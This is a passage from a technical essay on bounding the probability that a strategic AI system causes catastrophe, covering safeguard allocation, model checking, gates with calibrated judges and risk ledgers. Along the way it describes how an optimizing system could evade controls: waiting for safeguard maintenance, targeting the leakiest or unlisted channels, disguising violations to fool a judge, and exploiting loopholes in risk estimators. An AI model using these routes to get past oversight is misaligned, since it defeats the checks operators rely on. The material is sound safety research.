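1. If one channel has a higher leak rate than the rest, moving effort there from a better protected channel lowers the maximum.
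2. This remains possible until every protected channel has the same leak rate, θ.
3. A channel that would be below θ with no safeguards at all gets no effort, because improving it would not lower the maximum.

Each protected channel receives log₁₀(u_k / θ) units. Suppose θ is 10⁻³ and a fourth channel has a leak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ without safeguards. The operator can leave that channel unprotected, but would have to protect it if θ fell to 3 × 10⁻⁴.

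Putting all the effort into one channel is no longer the best response to random risk, because each further unit of effort on A removes less risk than the last. Unlike the cost-minimizing shares, worst-case allocation holds every channel to the same θ, even channels that take more effort to protect.

A failure budget counts every catastrophe equally, so the leak rates here should be equal. If some failures were more severe than others, an attacker who wanted to do the most damage would compare leak rate times severity, and the defender should equalize that product instead. If a failure in A did ten times as much harm as one in B or C, for example, A's leak rate should be a tenth of theirs.

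### The cost in the running example

If A, B and C would fail on every demand without safeguards, their present leak rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻² represent four, three and two units of effort, nine in total. This is almost exactly the best division for random demands, since the optimum would lower the random-failure total only from 2.80 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.797 × 10⁻⁴.

| Division | Total effort | Leak rates in A, B, C | Random-failure total | Worst case |
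|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 9 | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³, 10⁻² | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Equal leak rates, same effort | 9 | 10⁻³ in each | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Equal leak rates, within the budget | 10.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ in each | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |

Moving one unit of effort from A to C makes the worst case ten times better and the random-failure total 3.6 times worse. The system met its failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴ under random demands before the move, but afterwards it exceeds that budget by a factor of 3.3 under any pattern of demands. An operator who can't add more effort has to choose between a system that is safe only if it is not strategic and one that is always over budget.

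Holding every leak rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴ takes about 3.52 units per channel, or 17 percent more effort in total. That assumes the operator can take back some of the effort it put into A. If A's safeguards are already built and the operator can't recover any of that effort, the increase is 23 percent.

These percentages are low partly because of the assumptions behind them. If every channel would fail only one time in ten without safeguards, the operator has used six units of effort so far, and the same improvement takes 26 percent more. If a tenfold cut takes four times as much effort in C as in A or B, the increase is 41 percent, and C takes two thirds of all the effort. The increase would be larger still if each successive tenfold cut took more effort than the last, as it might once engineers have fixed the easy faults.

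### When the operator doesn't know whether the system is strategic

An operator might believe that the system is strategic with probability q and that demands otherwise arrive at random. The probability of catastrophe is then

q × (largest leak rate) + (1 − q) × (random-failure total).

If q is the probability that the system is strategic, the expected leak rate under the present division is q × 10⁻² + (1 − q) × 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. With equal leak rates and the same effort, it is 10⁻³ for any q. The two are equal when q is 0.074, so equal leak rates are better if the operator thinks the system has more than about a 7 percent chance of being strategic.

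The operator can also choose a division other than these two. The last two columns below give the best division of nine units for each q.

| Probability that the system is strategic | Present division | Equal leak rates | Best division | Its leak rates in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, 1.3 × 10⁻³, 5.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 10% | 12.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, 2.0 × 10⁻³, 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
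| 50% | 51.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 10 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁴, 1.2 × 10⁻³, 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

Even a 1 percent chance justifies moving some effort to C. Equal leak rates are best only when q is above about 63 percent, but when q is 50 percent they are within 3 percent of the best result.

Mixing the two aims uses the effort better but doesn't make it sufficient. If q is above roughly 0.24 percent, no division of nine units meets the failure budget, even on average. An operator who meets the budget only because q is small has a bound in name only, whereas equal leak rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ meet the budget for any q.

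Shan and Zhuang introduced this weighting for terrorism and applied it to 47 US urban areas, using published estimates of expected property losses and the $675 million in federal security grants those areas received in 2004. In one case, a nonstrategic attacker ignores defences and is equally likely to strike New York or Chicago. The best response is to spend $400 million on New York, $273 million on Chicago and nothing elsewhere.

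If the attacker is 80 percent likely to be strategic, the best division covers six areas and reduces the expected loss from an attack on any of them to $20.9 million. New York still gets the most, at $298 million, and Philadelphia gets $0.5 million. Boston gets nothing, because an attack there would cost only $18 million even without defences. If the attacker is 50 percent likely to be strategic, the best division covers five areas and gives New York and Chicago extra protection, since both kinds of attacker might strike them.

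Shan and Zhuang give an expected loss of $7.5 million for dividing the budget between New York and Chicago if the attacker is nonstrategic. A strategic attacker would attack San Francisco instead, where the loss is $57 million. Dividing the budget among six areas leads to a loss of $20.9 million with either attacker, so it has the lower expected loss if the probability that the attacker is strategic is above (20.9 − 7.5) / (57 − 7.5), or about 27 percent.

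That was the least favourable result for the strategic model in their main comparisons, which varied the effectiveness of defence and the number of areas a nonstrategic attacker might strike. In the others, defending against a strategic attacker became the better choice at a probability of such an attacker below 27 percent. When they also varied the budget, this break-even probability stayed below 42 percent. They acknowledge extreme cases where it is above 50 percent, so assuming a strategic attacker is not always the less damaging mistake.

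Channels A, B and C have a much lower break-even point of 7 percent because the present division leaves C so exposed. Both calculations assume that the defender knows how a nonstrategic attacker would distribute its attacks and how much each unit of defence achieves. Shan and Zhuang also warn that such models may be hard to use in practice and may not scale well to large problems.

Since the two divisions are so different, it can be worth spending resources to find out which kind of system one has. Nikoofal and Gümüs, in *On the Value of Terrorist’s Private Information*, find that knowing whether an attacker is strategic is worth more than knowing which target a nonstrategic attacker prefers. Their nonstrategic attacker ignores defences when choosing a target but adjusts its effort to the defences it finds there. The information is worth nothing when the defender has enough money to protect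 everything well.

If the operator in the running example thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is strategic, the best division without further information gives a probability of catastrophe of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴. If a perfect test showed whether the system was strategic before the operator divided the nine units, the average probability would fall to 0.1 × 10⁻³ + 0.9 × 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. A test for displacement between channels could provide part of this benefit, as long as the system did not recognize the test.

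### Too many channels to protect

Zhuang and Bier (2007) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*. They argue that a defender gains less from protecting targets against terrorists as the number of targets grows, because terrorists can redirect their effort to whatever is less defended. A government with many targets should therefore put relatively more into preparing for natural disasters, which do not shift in response to defenses.

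Zhuang and Bier illustrate this with a single target that is worth defending against terrorism but not against natural disasters. They then add a second target that the attacker values thirty times as highly. The defender's best policy is now to protect the new target from terrorism and the old one from natural disasters, which reduces its total spending by a tenth. Zhuang and Bier suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have been wrong to put so much more emphasis on terrorism than on disasters.

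A fixed amount of effort also protects each channel less as the number of channels grows. If n channels all start with a leak rate of 1, spreading E units of effort equally reduces each leak rate to 10^(−E/n). Nine units reduce it to 10⁻³ with three channels but only to about 3 × 10⁻² with six. Suppose engineers discover a hundred more channels, each with a demand frequency of one in a billion. Under random demands, these channels add at most 10⁻⁷ to the total, even without safeguards. Against an optimizer, the operator would need another 352 units of effort to hold each one's leak rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴.

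Zhuang and Bier minimize the sum of losses and spending, so their defender can decide that a threat is too expensive to counter. An operator with a fixed failure budget cannot accept the extra risk. If it lacks the resources to protect every channel, it has to close some of them, restrict what the system can do, or leave it switched off.

Closing a channel can be very effective if the operator then moves the freed effort to the remaining channels. If C is closed and all nine units go to A and B, each has a leak rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the failure budget.

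A safeguard can also cover every channel at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations because they can protect all the sites together. Zhuang and Bier also exempt intelligence and border security from their doubts. A monitor that stopped nine out of ten attempts in any channel would be worth three units of effort in the running example and 103 units with the hundred extra channels. This assumes that the monitor is as likely to catch attempts that would get past a channel's own safeguards as it is to catch other attempts.

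### Channels that cannot be tightened

Sometimes a leak rate cannot be reduced any further. If C is stuck at 10⁻², the worst case stays at 10⁻² however well the operator protects A and B. Minimizing the maximum then gives no reason to reduce the leak rates of A and B below 10⁻², and an operator who pursued only that goal could let the random-failure total rise to 10⁻², 36 times its present level.

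The remedy is to make the worst case as low as possible first, then use the remaining effort to minimize the random-failure total. C already uses two units, and the best use of the other seven leaves A and B at their present leak rates of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. An operator who cannot improve or close C therefore has no reason to change the division, and the system remains 33 times over its budget if it is strategic.

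### Leak rates that nobody knows

Worst-case allocation spares the operator the difficult task of estimating demand frequencies, but it requires another difficult estimate, the leak rate of every channel, including those that ordinary use hardly touches. A million ordinary demands would include about 10,000 on C, and would produce about ten failures there if C's leak rate were 10⁻³. Testers can get the same information much faster by sending demands straight to C, as long as those demands resemble what an optimizer would try.

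Errors in the estimates also matter more against an optimizer than under random demands. Suppose each of three channels has an estimated leak rate of 10⁻³, and each true leak rate is equally likely to be three times higher or three times lower. Random demands average over these errors, so the expected failure probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻³. An optimizer that knows the true rates picks the leakiest channel, so its expected success rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻³. With thirty channels, it would almost certainly find one at 3 × 10⁻³. The operator should therefore equalize upper limits on the leak rates rather than the estimates themselves, which means giving extra protection to channels it understands poorly.

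Extra protection might reveal weak points to the attacker, though. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) describes this dilemma for a defender who knows more than the attacker about which sites are weak and has to commit its defences first. Protecting one site heavily reduces the harm an attack there would do, but may also signal that the site is weak. The signal is useless to an attacker once the leak rates are actually equal, so it is a problem mainly for an operator who has protected a channel enough to draw attention to it but not enough to fix it.

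### Attackers who try harder

All of these calculations treat a leak rate as a property of the safeguards. Zhuang and Bier let the attacker choose how much effort to put in, and find that stronger defences can make it either give up or try harder. In one of their examples, an attack on a single target does damage with probability

a / (10 × (a + d + 1)),

where a is the attacker's effort and d is the defender's. The attacker pays 1 for each unit of effort and gains 500 if the attack succeeds. With no defence, its best choice is an effort of about 6.1, and the probability of damage is 8.6 percent. If the defender spends 4 units and the attacker's effort stays the same, the probability falls to 5.5 percent. But the attacker's best response is to raise its effort to 10.8, which brings the probability back up to 6.8 percent. The defender gets little more than half of the improvement it expected.

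In this example, more defence always lowers the probability of damage. The attacker's effort peaks when the defender spends 11.5 units, then declines, and falls to zero at 49. Zhuang and Bier also show that a defender generally does at least as well by announcing its defences as by hiding them, because an attacker can only be deterred by defences it knows about. They caution that the quantities in their model are hard to estimate, and they intend the model for qualitative insight.

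For an AI system, effort might be the computing time it spends looking for a way past a safeguard. Two channels with equal leak rates against a brief search could have very different rates against a long one. If an hour's search succeeds with probability 10⁻³ in both A and C, but a day's search succeeds with probability 10⁻³ in A and 10⁻¹ in C, then a system that can search for a day is a hundred times as likely to get through C as through A. Worst-case allocation therefore has to use the highest leak rates the system can achieve with all the effort available to it, and an operator can be sure of those rates only if it has a uniform bound for each channel.

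## Proving bounds that hold for every behaviour

A uniform bound has to cover all of a system's behaviours, but tests only sample them. If engineers have a complete mathematical model of what the system can do and what may happen as a result, a computer can search for the worst behaviour and calculate its failure probability.

### The worst policy in a known model

The usual model is a Markov decision process. It lists the states that the system and its surroundings can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. It also labels the catastrophic states. The model does not specify which action the system takes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on everything that has happened so far, and each policy gives every event a definite probability.

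Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, review software that checks such models against a requirement, for example that the probability of reaching a catastrophic state is at most 10⁻⁴. The model passes only if the requirement holds under every policy, "regardless of any adversarial behaviour". *Scalable Probabilistic Models for 802.11 Protocol Verification*, which concerns wireless networks, calls the policy itself an adversary. The adversary stands for every choice that the engineers can't predict, whether or not the system making it is hostile.

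Let V(s) be the highest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state s. V is 1 in a catastrophic state and 0 in a state from which no catastrophe can follow. In every other state,

V(s) = the maximum, over the available actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The worst action is the one that leads, on average, to the states with the worst futures. V appears on both sides, so the equation is recursive.

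For example, suppose technicians switch off channel C's safeguards for maintenance on a random 1 percent of days, and on other days those safeguards stop every attempt. On any day, an attempt through A succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴ and one through B with probability 10⁻³. The optimizer has one attempt. Each morning it sees whether C is under maintenance, then either acts or waits. Let V_n be its best chance of success with n days left, before it sees that day's schedule.

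1. On the last day, there is a 1 percent chance of maintenance, and then an attempt on C always succeeds. Otherwise B is the best channel. So V₁ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.01099.
2. With two days left and no maintenance today, using B now succeeds with probability 0.001, while waiting is worth 0.01099. The optimizer waits, so V₂ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01099, or about 0.021.
3. The same comparison holds on every earlier day, so V_n = 0.01 + 0.99 × V_{n−1}. Over a year this comes to about 0.97.

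An engineer who tested C on random days would have estimated its leak rate at 0.01. The calculation identifies a policy almost a hundred times as dangerous: waiting for maintenance and trying B only if the year runs out.

Hiding the maintenance schedule would bring the optimizer's chance back down to 0.01. But bounds that depend on what a system cannot see are much harder to compute, and no algorithm can compute them for every model. The safe shortcut is to assume that the system sees everything, since extra information cannot lower the best it can do. How much this assumption raises the bound varies between models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which players gather fruit before a raven arrives. In a version where someone secretly removes fruit before the start, letting the players see what is missing raises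 their highest winning probability only from 0.660 to 0.666. In the maintenance example, assuming that the system sees everything raises the bound from 0.01 to 0.97.

The time needed to solve the recursive equation grows only polynomially with the number of states. Most tools use value iteration, which starts from low values and applies the equation repeatedly. If it stops too early, the answer is too low, which is unsafe when the answer is a failure probability. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting for the ordinary board game, which has about 22,500 states, the computed winning probability fell from 0.631 to 0.582. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) cites extensions that also compute an upper limit, which is needed to show that a failure probability stays within its share of the budget.

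An auditor can check an upper limit without repeating the search. If a table of non-negative values has 1 for every catastrophic state and at least the right-hand side of the equation for every other state, then each entry is at least V for that state. If the entry for the starting state is also no larger than the channel's share, the channel has a uniform bound.

### One choice across several channels

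Adding up the channels' worst cases can overstate the total, because a system with one attempt can't use every channel. If two channels each have a leak rate of 10⁻³, their maxima sum to 2 × 10⁻³, but the true maximum is 10⁻³.

If one model contains all the channels, engineers can avoid this by giving every catastrophic state the same label and computing a single maximum. They need a more detailed method when the channels have to stay separate, for example because one kind of catastrophe is worse than another. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three actions and two target states. The target states can stand for failures in two channels.

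| Action | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The separate maxima, 0.6 and 0.8, add up to 1.4, but the largest sum any policy can reach is 1.0. That sum comes from an action that is not the worst for either channel, so engineers who studied only the worst policy for each channel would miss that action.

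A policy can also reach any mixture of these pairs by picking among the three actions at random. The Pareto curve consists of the pairs in which neither probability can rise without the other falling. Etessami and colleagues use linear programming to decide whether any policy can reach a given pair of probabilities, in time polynomial in the size of the model. The exact curve can have too many corners to list, but the researchers can approximate it as closely as an engineer wants.

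With a joint model, teams cannot each work on their own channel alone. To stay independent, they have to add their separate maxima and accept that the sum can overstate the true worst total. With K channels, the sum is at most K times that total, because no single maximum can exceed it.

### When the model has to be learned

Nobody can write down a complete Markov decision process for an AI agent that sends emails and runs code on the open internet. Its operator has to learn a model from data, and several models may fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to bound the probability of harm without knowing which model is right.

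They compare the problem to a committee of equally credible experts, one of whom has the correct theory. The average of the experts' harm estimates can be too low if the others' estimates are lower than the correct expert's, but the highest estimate can't be too low because it is at least as high as the correct one.

Theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues give each one a prior probability and update it on the data to get a posterior probability. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and those ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest estimate from the remaining theories. Let w be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is below δ × w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is valid at all times and for every proposed action.

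1. Data can make the true theory look implausible, but only rarely. The probability that its posterior ever falls below δ × w is at most δ.
2. Otherwise its posterior is always at least δ × w, which is more than α.
3. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most 1, so the true theory always holds more than a fraction α of it and stays in the set.
4. The highest estimate in the set is therefore at least as high as the true theory's.

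Because the bound covers every proposed action at once, an optimizer can't get past it by choosing its action carefully.

The bound can be far above the likely risk. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, and the probability of harm from an action under them is 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² respectively. The average weighted by the posteriors is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If α is 5 × 10⁻⁴, the third theory stays in the set and the bound is 10⁻², so an operator with a failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴ would reject an action that is probably safe. The budget also has to cover δ, the chance that the bound is wrong. If the operator sets aside 10⁻⁴ for δ and the true theory's prior is 1 percent, α has to be below one in a million, and the operator may then have to reject an action because of a very implausible theory.

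Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simple game. An agent chooses up to 25 times among ten options with uncertain rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too high. The 1,024 possible theories are equally likely at the start, so a δ of 5 percent requires an α below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost everything, and when α was close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The limit on each action has to be much smaller than the limit on the whole run. Even a safeguard that knew the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10 percent risk per choice, because 25 such choices would end in an explosion 93 percent of the time.

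The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. The operator also needs a lower limit on that prior, without knowing which theory is true. If the true theory is missing, every theory on the list might underestimate the harm, and the proof does not cover that case. Bengio and colleagues also present a simpler bound that needs no α, but it holds only after an unknown number of observations. It also assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, which would not be true for an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

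The proof also assumes exact posteriors, which take far too much computation for realistic problems. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate them, and ask how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the resulting risk estimator. Such loopholes would bring back the unproven gap, this time in the safeguard.

### A margin for attacks on the safeguard

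*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies a gate that checks each action of an AI agent before it takes effect. For an assistant that sends emails and transfers money, for example, the gate can check a daily cap on transfers exactly. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is harder to check because it depends on a judge, a model that scores each message and can be wrong.

Suppose the assistant takes H steps and the operator accepts a probability d that at least one violation gets through. Ray calibrates the judge on known violations so that it misses each one with probability at most d/H. By the union bound, the probability that at least one violation gets through is then at most d.

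An attacker may be able to change what the judge reads without changing the action, for instance by inserting a few words into a document. Let m be the most that any such change, within a fixed size limit, can add to the probability of a miss at one step. The total is then at most d + H × m, or 1 if that is smaller.

With d = 0.05 and H = 50, the budget allows the judge a 0.001 probability of missing a violation at each step. If m is also 0.001, the bound doubles to 0.10. If m is 0.02, the formula gives 1.05 and the bound is useless. The operator can restore the original 0.05 by calibrating the judge to d/H − m instead of d/H. For m = 0.0004, the new target is 0.0006, and 50 × (0.0006 + 0.0004) = 0.05. This works only if m is below 0.001, because otherwise the target would be zero or negative.

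A stricter target makes the gate block more harmless actions and requires more data. The calibration in effect adds one imaginary miss to the record, so certifying a miss rate of 0.001 takes at least 999 known violations, even if the judge catches them all. Ray had 35 violations and calibrated on half of them at a time. At a limit of 5 percent, the only rule that passed for any of the 23 judges was to block everything.

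The operator also needs a proven upper limit on m. Testing attacks gives only a lower limit, as Ray acknowledges, because a better attack may exist. And m covers only how an attacker disguises a violation, not which violation it chooses. Ray's bound therefore holds for every disguise of a limited size, but only if violations in use resemble the known ones, as the calibration assumes. An optimizer could instead pick the kind of violation that the judge misses most often.

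Blocking can also change what an agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. An operator could not use any record of ungated behaviour to tell which system it has.

### Channels that nobody has listed

An operator might give A, B and C shares of 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ each and reserve the remaining 0.3 × 10⁻⁴ for channels that nobody has thought of. The shares add up to the failure budget, but nothing keeps failures through unknown channels within the reserve. If an optimizer finds a channel with no safeguards, its attempt succeeds every time. The reserve can still cover a channel that engineers discover later and manage to bound.

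A gate can do better by refusing everything its rules do not permit. In one class of rules that Ray analyses, "missing cases go to bad", so the gate treats any case the rules leave out as a violation. All unlisted actions then belong to a single listed channel, in which the gate lets through something it should have refused. Engineers can examine the gate's code and try to prove a limit for that channel. If they can hold it to 0.3 × 10⁻⁴, the reserve becomes a real share of the budget. Refusing by default also blocks close variants of a forbidden plan, which a list of bans would miss.

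The method covers unlisted actions, but it does not cover unlisted effects of permitted actions or any action that bypasses the gate, so those need their own bounds. For example, an assistant with permission to email a supplier could still send harmful instructions, and an agent that has broken out of its restricted environment could act without going through the gate.

Some rules can't be enforced this way. Ray's example is a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The gate must allow or refuse a payment before it's clear whether the confirmation will come. It can't recall the payment later, and refusing it would also stop agents that were going to comply.

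### What lies outside the model

Volk and colleagues' board game shows how much a bound can depend on small errors in a model. With a fair six-sided die, no policy wins with probability above 0.631. If each face may instead have any probability from 5/36 to 7/36, the highest winning probability lies between 0.43 and 0.80, depending on the die. If winning stood for a catastrophe, the 0.631 bound could be too low for a slightly loaded die. An engineer could instead use 0.80, which holds for every policy and every die in that range but may not hold for dice outside it.

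Critics of formal verification for AI doubt that anyone can find such ranges for the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, quotes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Dickson argues that proofs will apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that its software would run correctly, but not that it would land safely, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that one proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

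Dickson also writes that advocates expect proofs of "failure rates of 0%" for complex systems in the physical world. Agustín Martínez-Suñe replied that this misdescribes the framework, which aims for a bound on the probability of failure that need not be zero. He is right about Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, whose definition of a guarantee includes upper limits on probability. But his reply doesn't answer Dickson's point about models, because a proof that the probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁴ can be wrong about the world for the same reasons as a proof that failure is impossible.

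The online defence replies that a model can be true without being precise. A model might specify only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and engineers could rely on that without knowing the exact temperature or measuring every starting condition. It is difficult to make the model broad enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful, since a model that allows anything gives a bound of 1. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that this is feasible "risible".

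The defence's example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot won some of its matches against people, although the simulation had no certified limit on its error. This shows that a rough model can be good enough for a task, but a bound on a rare catastrophe requires much more than that.

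The defence also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, more cautious controller when observations depart from the model. The same commenter objected that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is too strong, because the guarantee holds only while the model is accurate, and a monitor can check whether it still is. But the monitor has to detect the departure before any irreversible harm occurs.

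With a backup controller, engineers need to prove only that, over the next few steps, the advanced system will not reach a state from which the backup could not recover. Errors in the model have less time to build up over a short period, but the operator needs many more proofs. Renewing the guarantee every day for a year divides a failure budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴ into 365 parts of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ each. The system also chooses each day's actions after seeing how earlier days went, so the operator needs a ledger that stays valid when later risks depend on earlier results.

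## Adding up bounds when the system picks each step

The calculations for channels A, B and C have so far assumed that the optimizer makes one harmful attempt a year. An AI system that acts many times a day could make far more. If each attempt on C succeeds with probability 0.01, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For a hundred attempts, that is 63 percent.

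| Attempts | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |

The failure budget is 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.03 percent, so even A exceeds it by the fourth attempt. Worst-case allocation produced equal leak rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which allow only one attempt within the budget.

### What a failed attempt leaves behind

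Attempts are often not independent, because a system may keep some of its progress from earlier ones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a dangerous task as a series of milestones that an AI agent must pass in order. Suppose there are four milestones, and each attempt at one has a 1 percent chance of success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has about a one in a million chance of finishing within a hundred attempts. If it keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance is 1.8 percent, nearly 20,000 times as high.

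The same test results can therefore justify very different limits on attempts. Suppose evaluators start an agent at each of the four milestones ten times, and it fails every time. They want 97.5 percent confidence that the agent would finish the whole task with probability at most 1 percent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that these results justify allowing up to 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but only 10 if they erase none.

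Their result also covers agents that adapt as they go, provided the chance of passing each milestone never rises above the tested figure, whatever has happened before. Limiting the average chance is not enough. Suppose an administrator leaves a password exposed in 1 percent of cases, and an agent that finds it can pass both milestones of a two-part task. Testers who start the agent afresh at each milestone measure a 1 percent success rate at both. Multiplying the two rates gives one in 10,000, but the true probability of finishing is 1 percent, because an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second.

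### The ledger result

An operator can keep a running total of the risk that a system has used, called a ledger. A gate applies two rules before each action:

1. It assigns the action a charge at least as high as the probability that the action causes a catastrophe, given everything that has happened so far.
2. It adds the charge to the total of all earlier charges, and refuses the action if the new total would exceed the failure budget B.

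The probability of catastrophe is then at most B, however the system chooses its actions. This is adversarial composition, meaning this bound holds even if an adversary picks each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

For the proof, let X_t be 1 if the action at step t causes a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and let c_t be the charge at that step. Both are 0 if the gate refuses the action. Let H_t be everything that has happened before the action takes effect, including the system's choice of action.

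1. By the first rule, E[X_t | H_t] ≤ c_t.
2. Averaging over all possible histories gives E[X_t] ≤ E[c_t].
3. Adding up the steps gives E[X₁ + X₂ + …] ≤ E[c₁ + c₂ + …].
4. By the second rule, the charges add up to at most B in every history, so their average total is also at most B.
5. The number of catastrophes is at least 1 whenever there is one, so the probability of at least one is at most B.

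The result holds even though the charges depend on the system's choices, because no sequence of choices can take their total above B. The steps don't have to be independent either. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for expected harm, which reduces to this one if every catastrophe counts as 1 and everything else as 0.

In the running example, each attempt on A adds 10⁻⁴ to the sum, so three attempts use up the budget of 3 × 10⁻⁴. An attempt on B would add 10⁻³ and one on C would add 10⁻², so the gate blocks both from the start. The sum is very close to the true risk, since three independent attempts on A succeed at least once with probability 2.9997 × 10⁻⁴.

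The first rule is demanding because a harmless action can make the next one more dangerous. If the system learns from a maintenance schedule that a channel's safeguard is off, the lookup can have a charge of zero, but the gate has to raise the charge for using that channel to 1. With the four milestones, passing the first three causes no catastrophe and has a charge of zero. An attempt on the fourth then has a charge of 10⁻², and the gate refuses it.

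The operator also cannot refund a charge because an action turned out well. With refunds, an optimizer could keep trying channel A until it succeeded, and the ledger would total zero after every failed attempt. A refund is safe only if the operator cancels the action before it can have any effect.

A system limited to three actions a year is not much use. For a system that takes a thousand actions a day, the average charge can be only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so almost all of its actions must have a charge at or near zero. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes and allows three without a charge: reading data, adding new records and making small payments. The gate deducts charges for the rest from a limited reserve. When the reserve is too low, the gate substitutes a safer action, such as logging a proposed deletion or drafting a large payment for a person to approve.

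### Adaptive composition in differential privacy

Researchers who protect personal data have a similar problem. Each published statistic about a database reveals a little about the people in it, and an analyst can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. Differential privacy limits what each answer can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise to the answer.

The definition compares two databases, x and x′, that differ in a single person's record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

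P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5 percent. A larger ε means less privacy. δ is roughly the probability that the loss of privacy is much worse than ε.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, set out two established rules for combining k analyses. Basic composition adds the parameters:

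total ε = ε₁ + … + ε_k and total δ = δ₁ + … + δ_k.

Advanced composition gives a smaller total for ε in return for a small extra failure probability δ̂, which the analyst chooses. If every analysis has the same ε and δ,

total ε = ε × (e^ε − 1) × k + ε × √(2k × ln(1/δ̂)) and total δ = kδ + δ̂.

For a hundred analyses with ε = 0.1, basic composition gives a total of 10. With δ̂ set to one in a million, advanced composition gives 1.05 + 5.26, or about 6.3. Because ε is an exponent, a total of 10 allows the probability of a result to differ by a factor of about 22,000 between the two databases, while a total of 6.3 allows a factor of about 550.

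The combined bound is lower than the sum of the separate bounds because positive and negative privacy losses partly cancel. The privacy loss from an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under the two databases. It can be negative because noise sometimes makes an answer more probable under the wrong database. When ε is 0.1, the least favourable kind of analysis has a loss of either +0.1 or −0.1, with an average of about 0.005. After a hundred analyses, the average total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. The total could reach 10 only if all hundred losses were positive. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the formula that uses this smaller average and reduces the bound from 6.3 to about 5.8.

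Both rules allow an adversary to choose each analysis after seeing earlier results, but they require the analyst to fix the number of analyses and all the values of ε and δ in advance. An analyst may want to decide these along the way, for example by using the rest of the budget on one last question. To allow this, Rogers and colleagues introduced privacy filters, which are rules that use the parameters so far to stop the analysis before the total exceeds a limit set at the start.

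They proved that a filter can simply add up the parameters as the analyst chooses them, much as a ledger adds up charges. Putting those parameters into the advanced formula does not always give a valid limit. Rogers and colleagues found a valid filter whose total grows at the same rate as the advanced formula, but with larger constants. Whitehouse and colleagues later removed this disadvantage. Under their filter, the analyst may continue as long as

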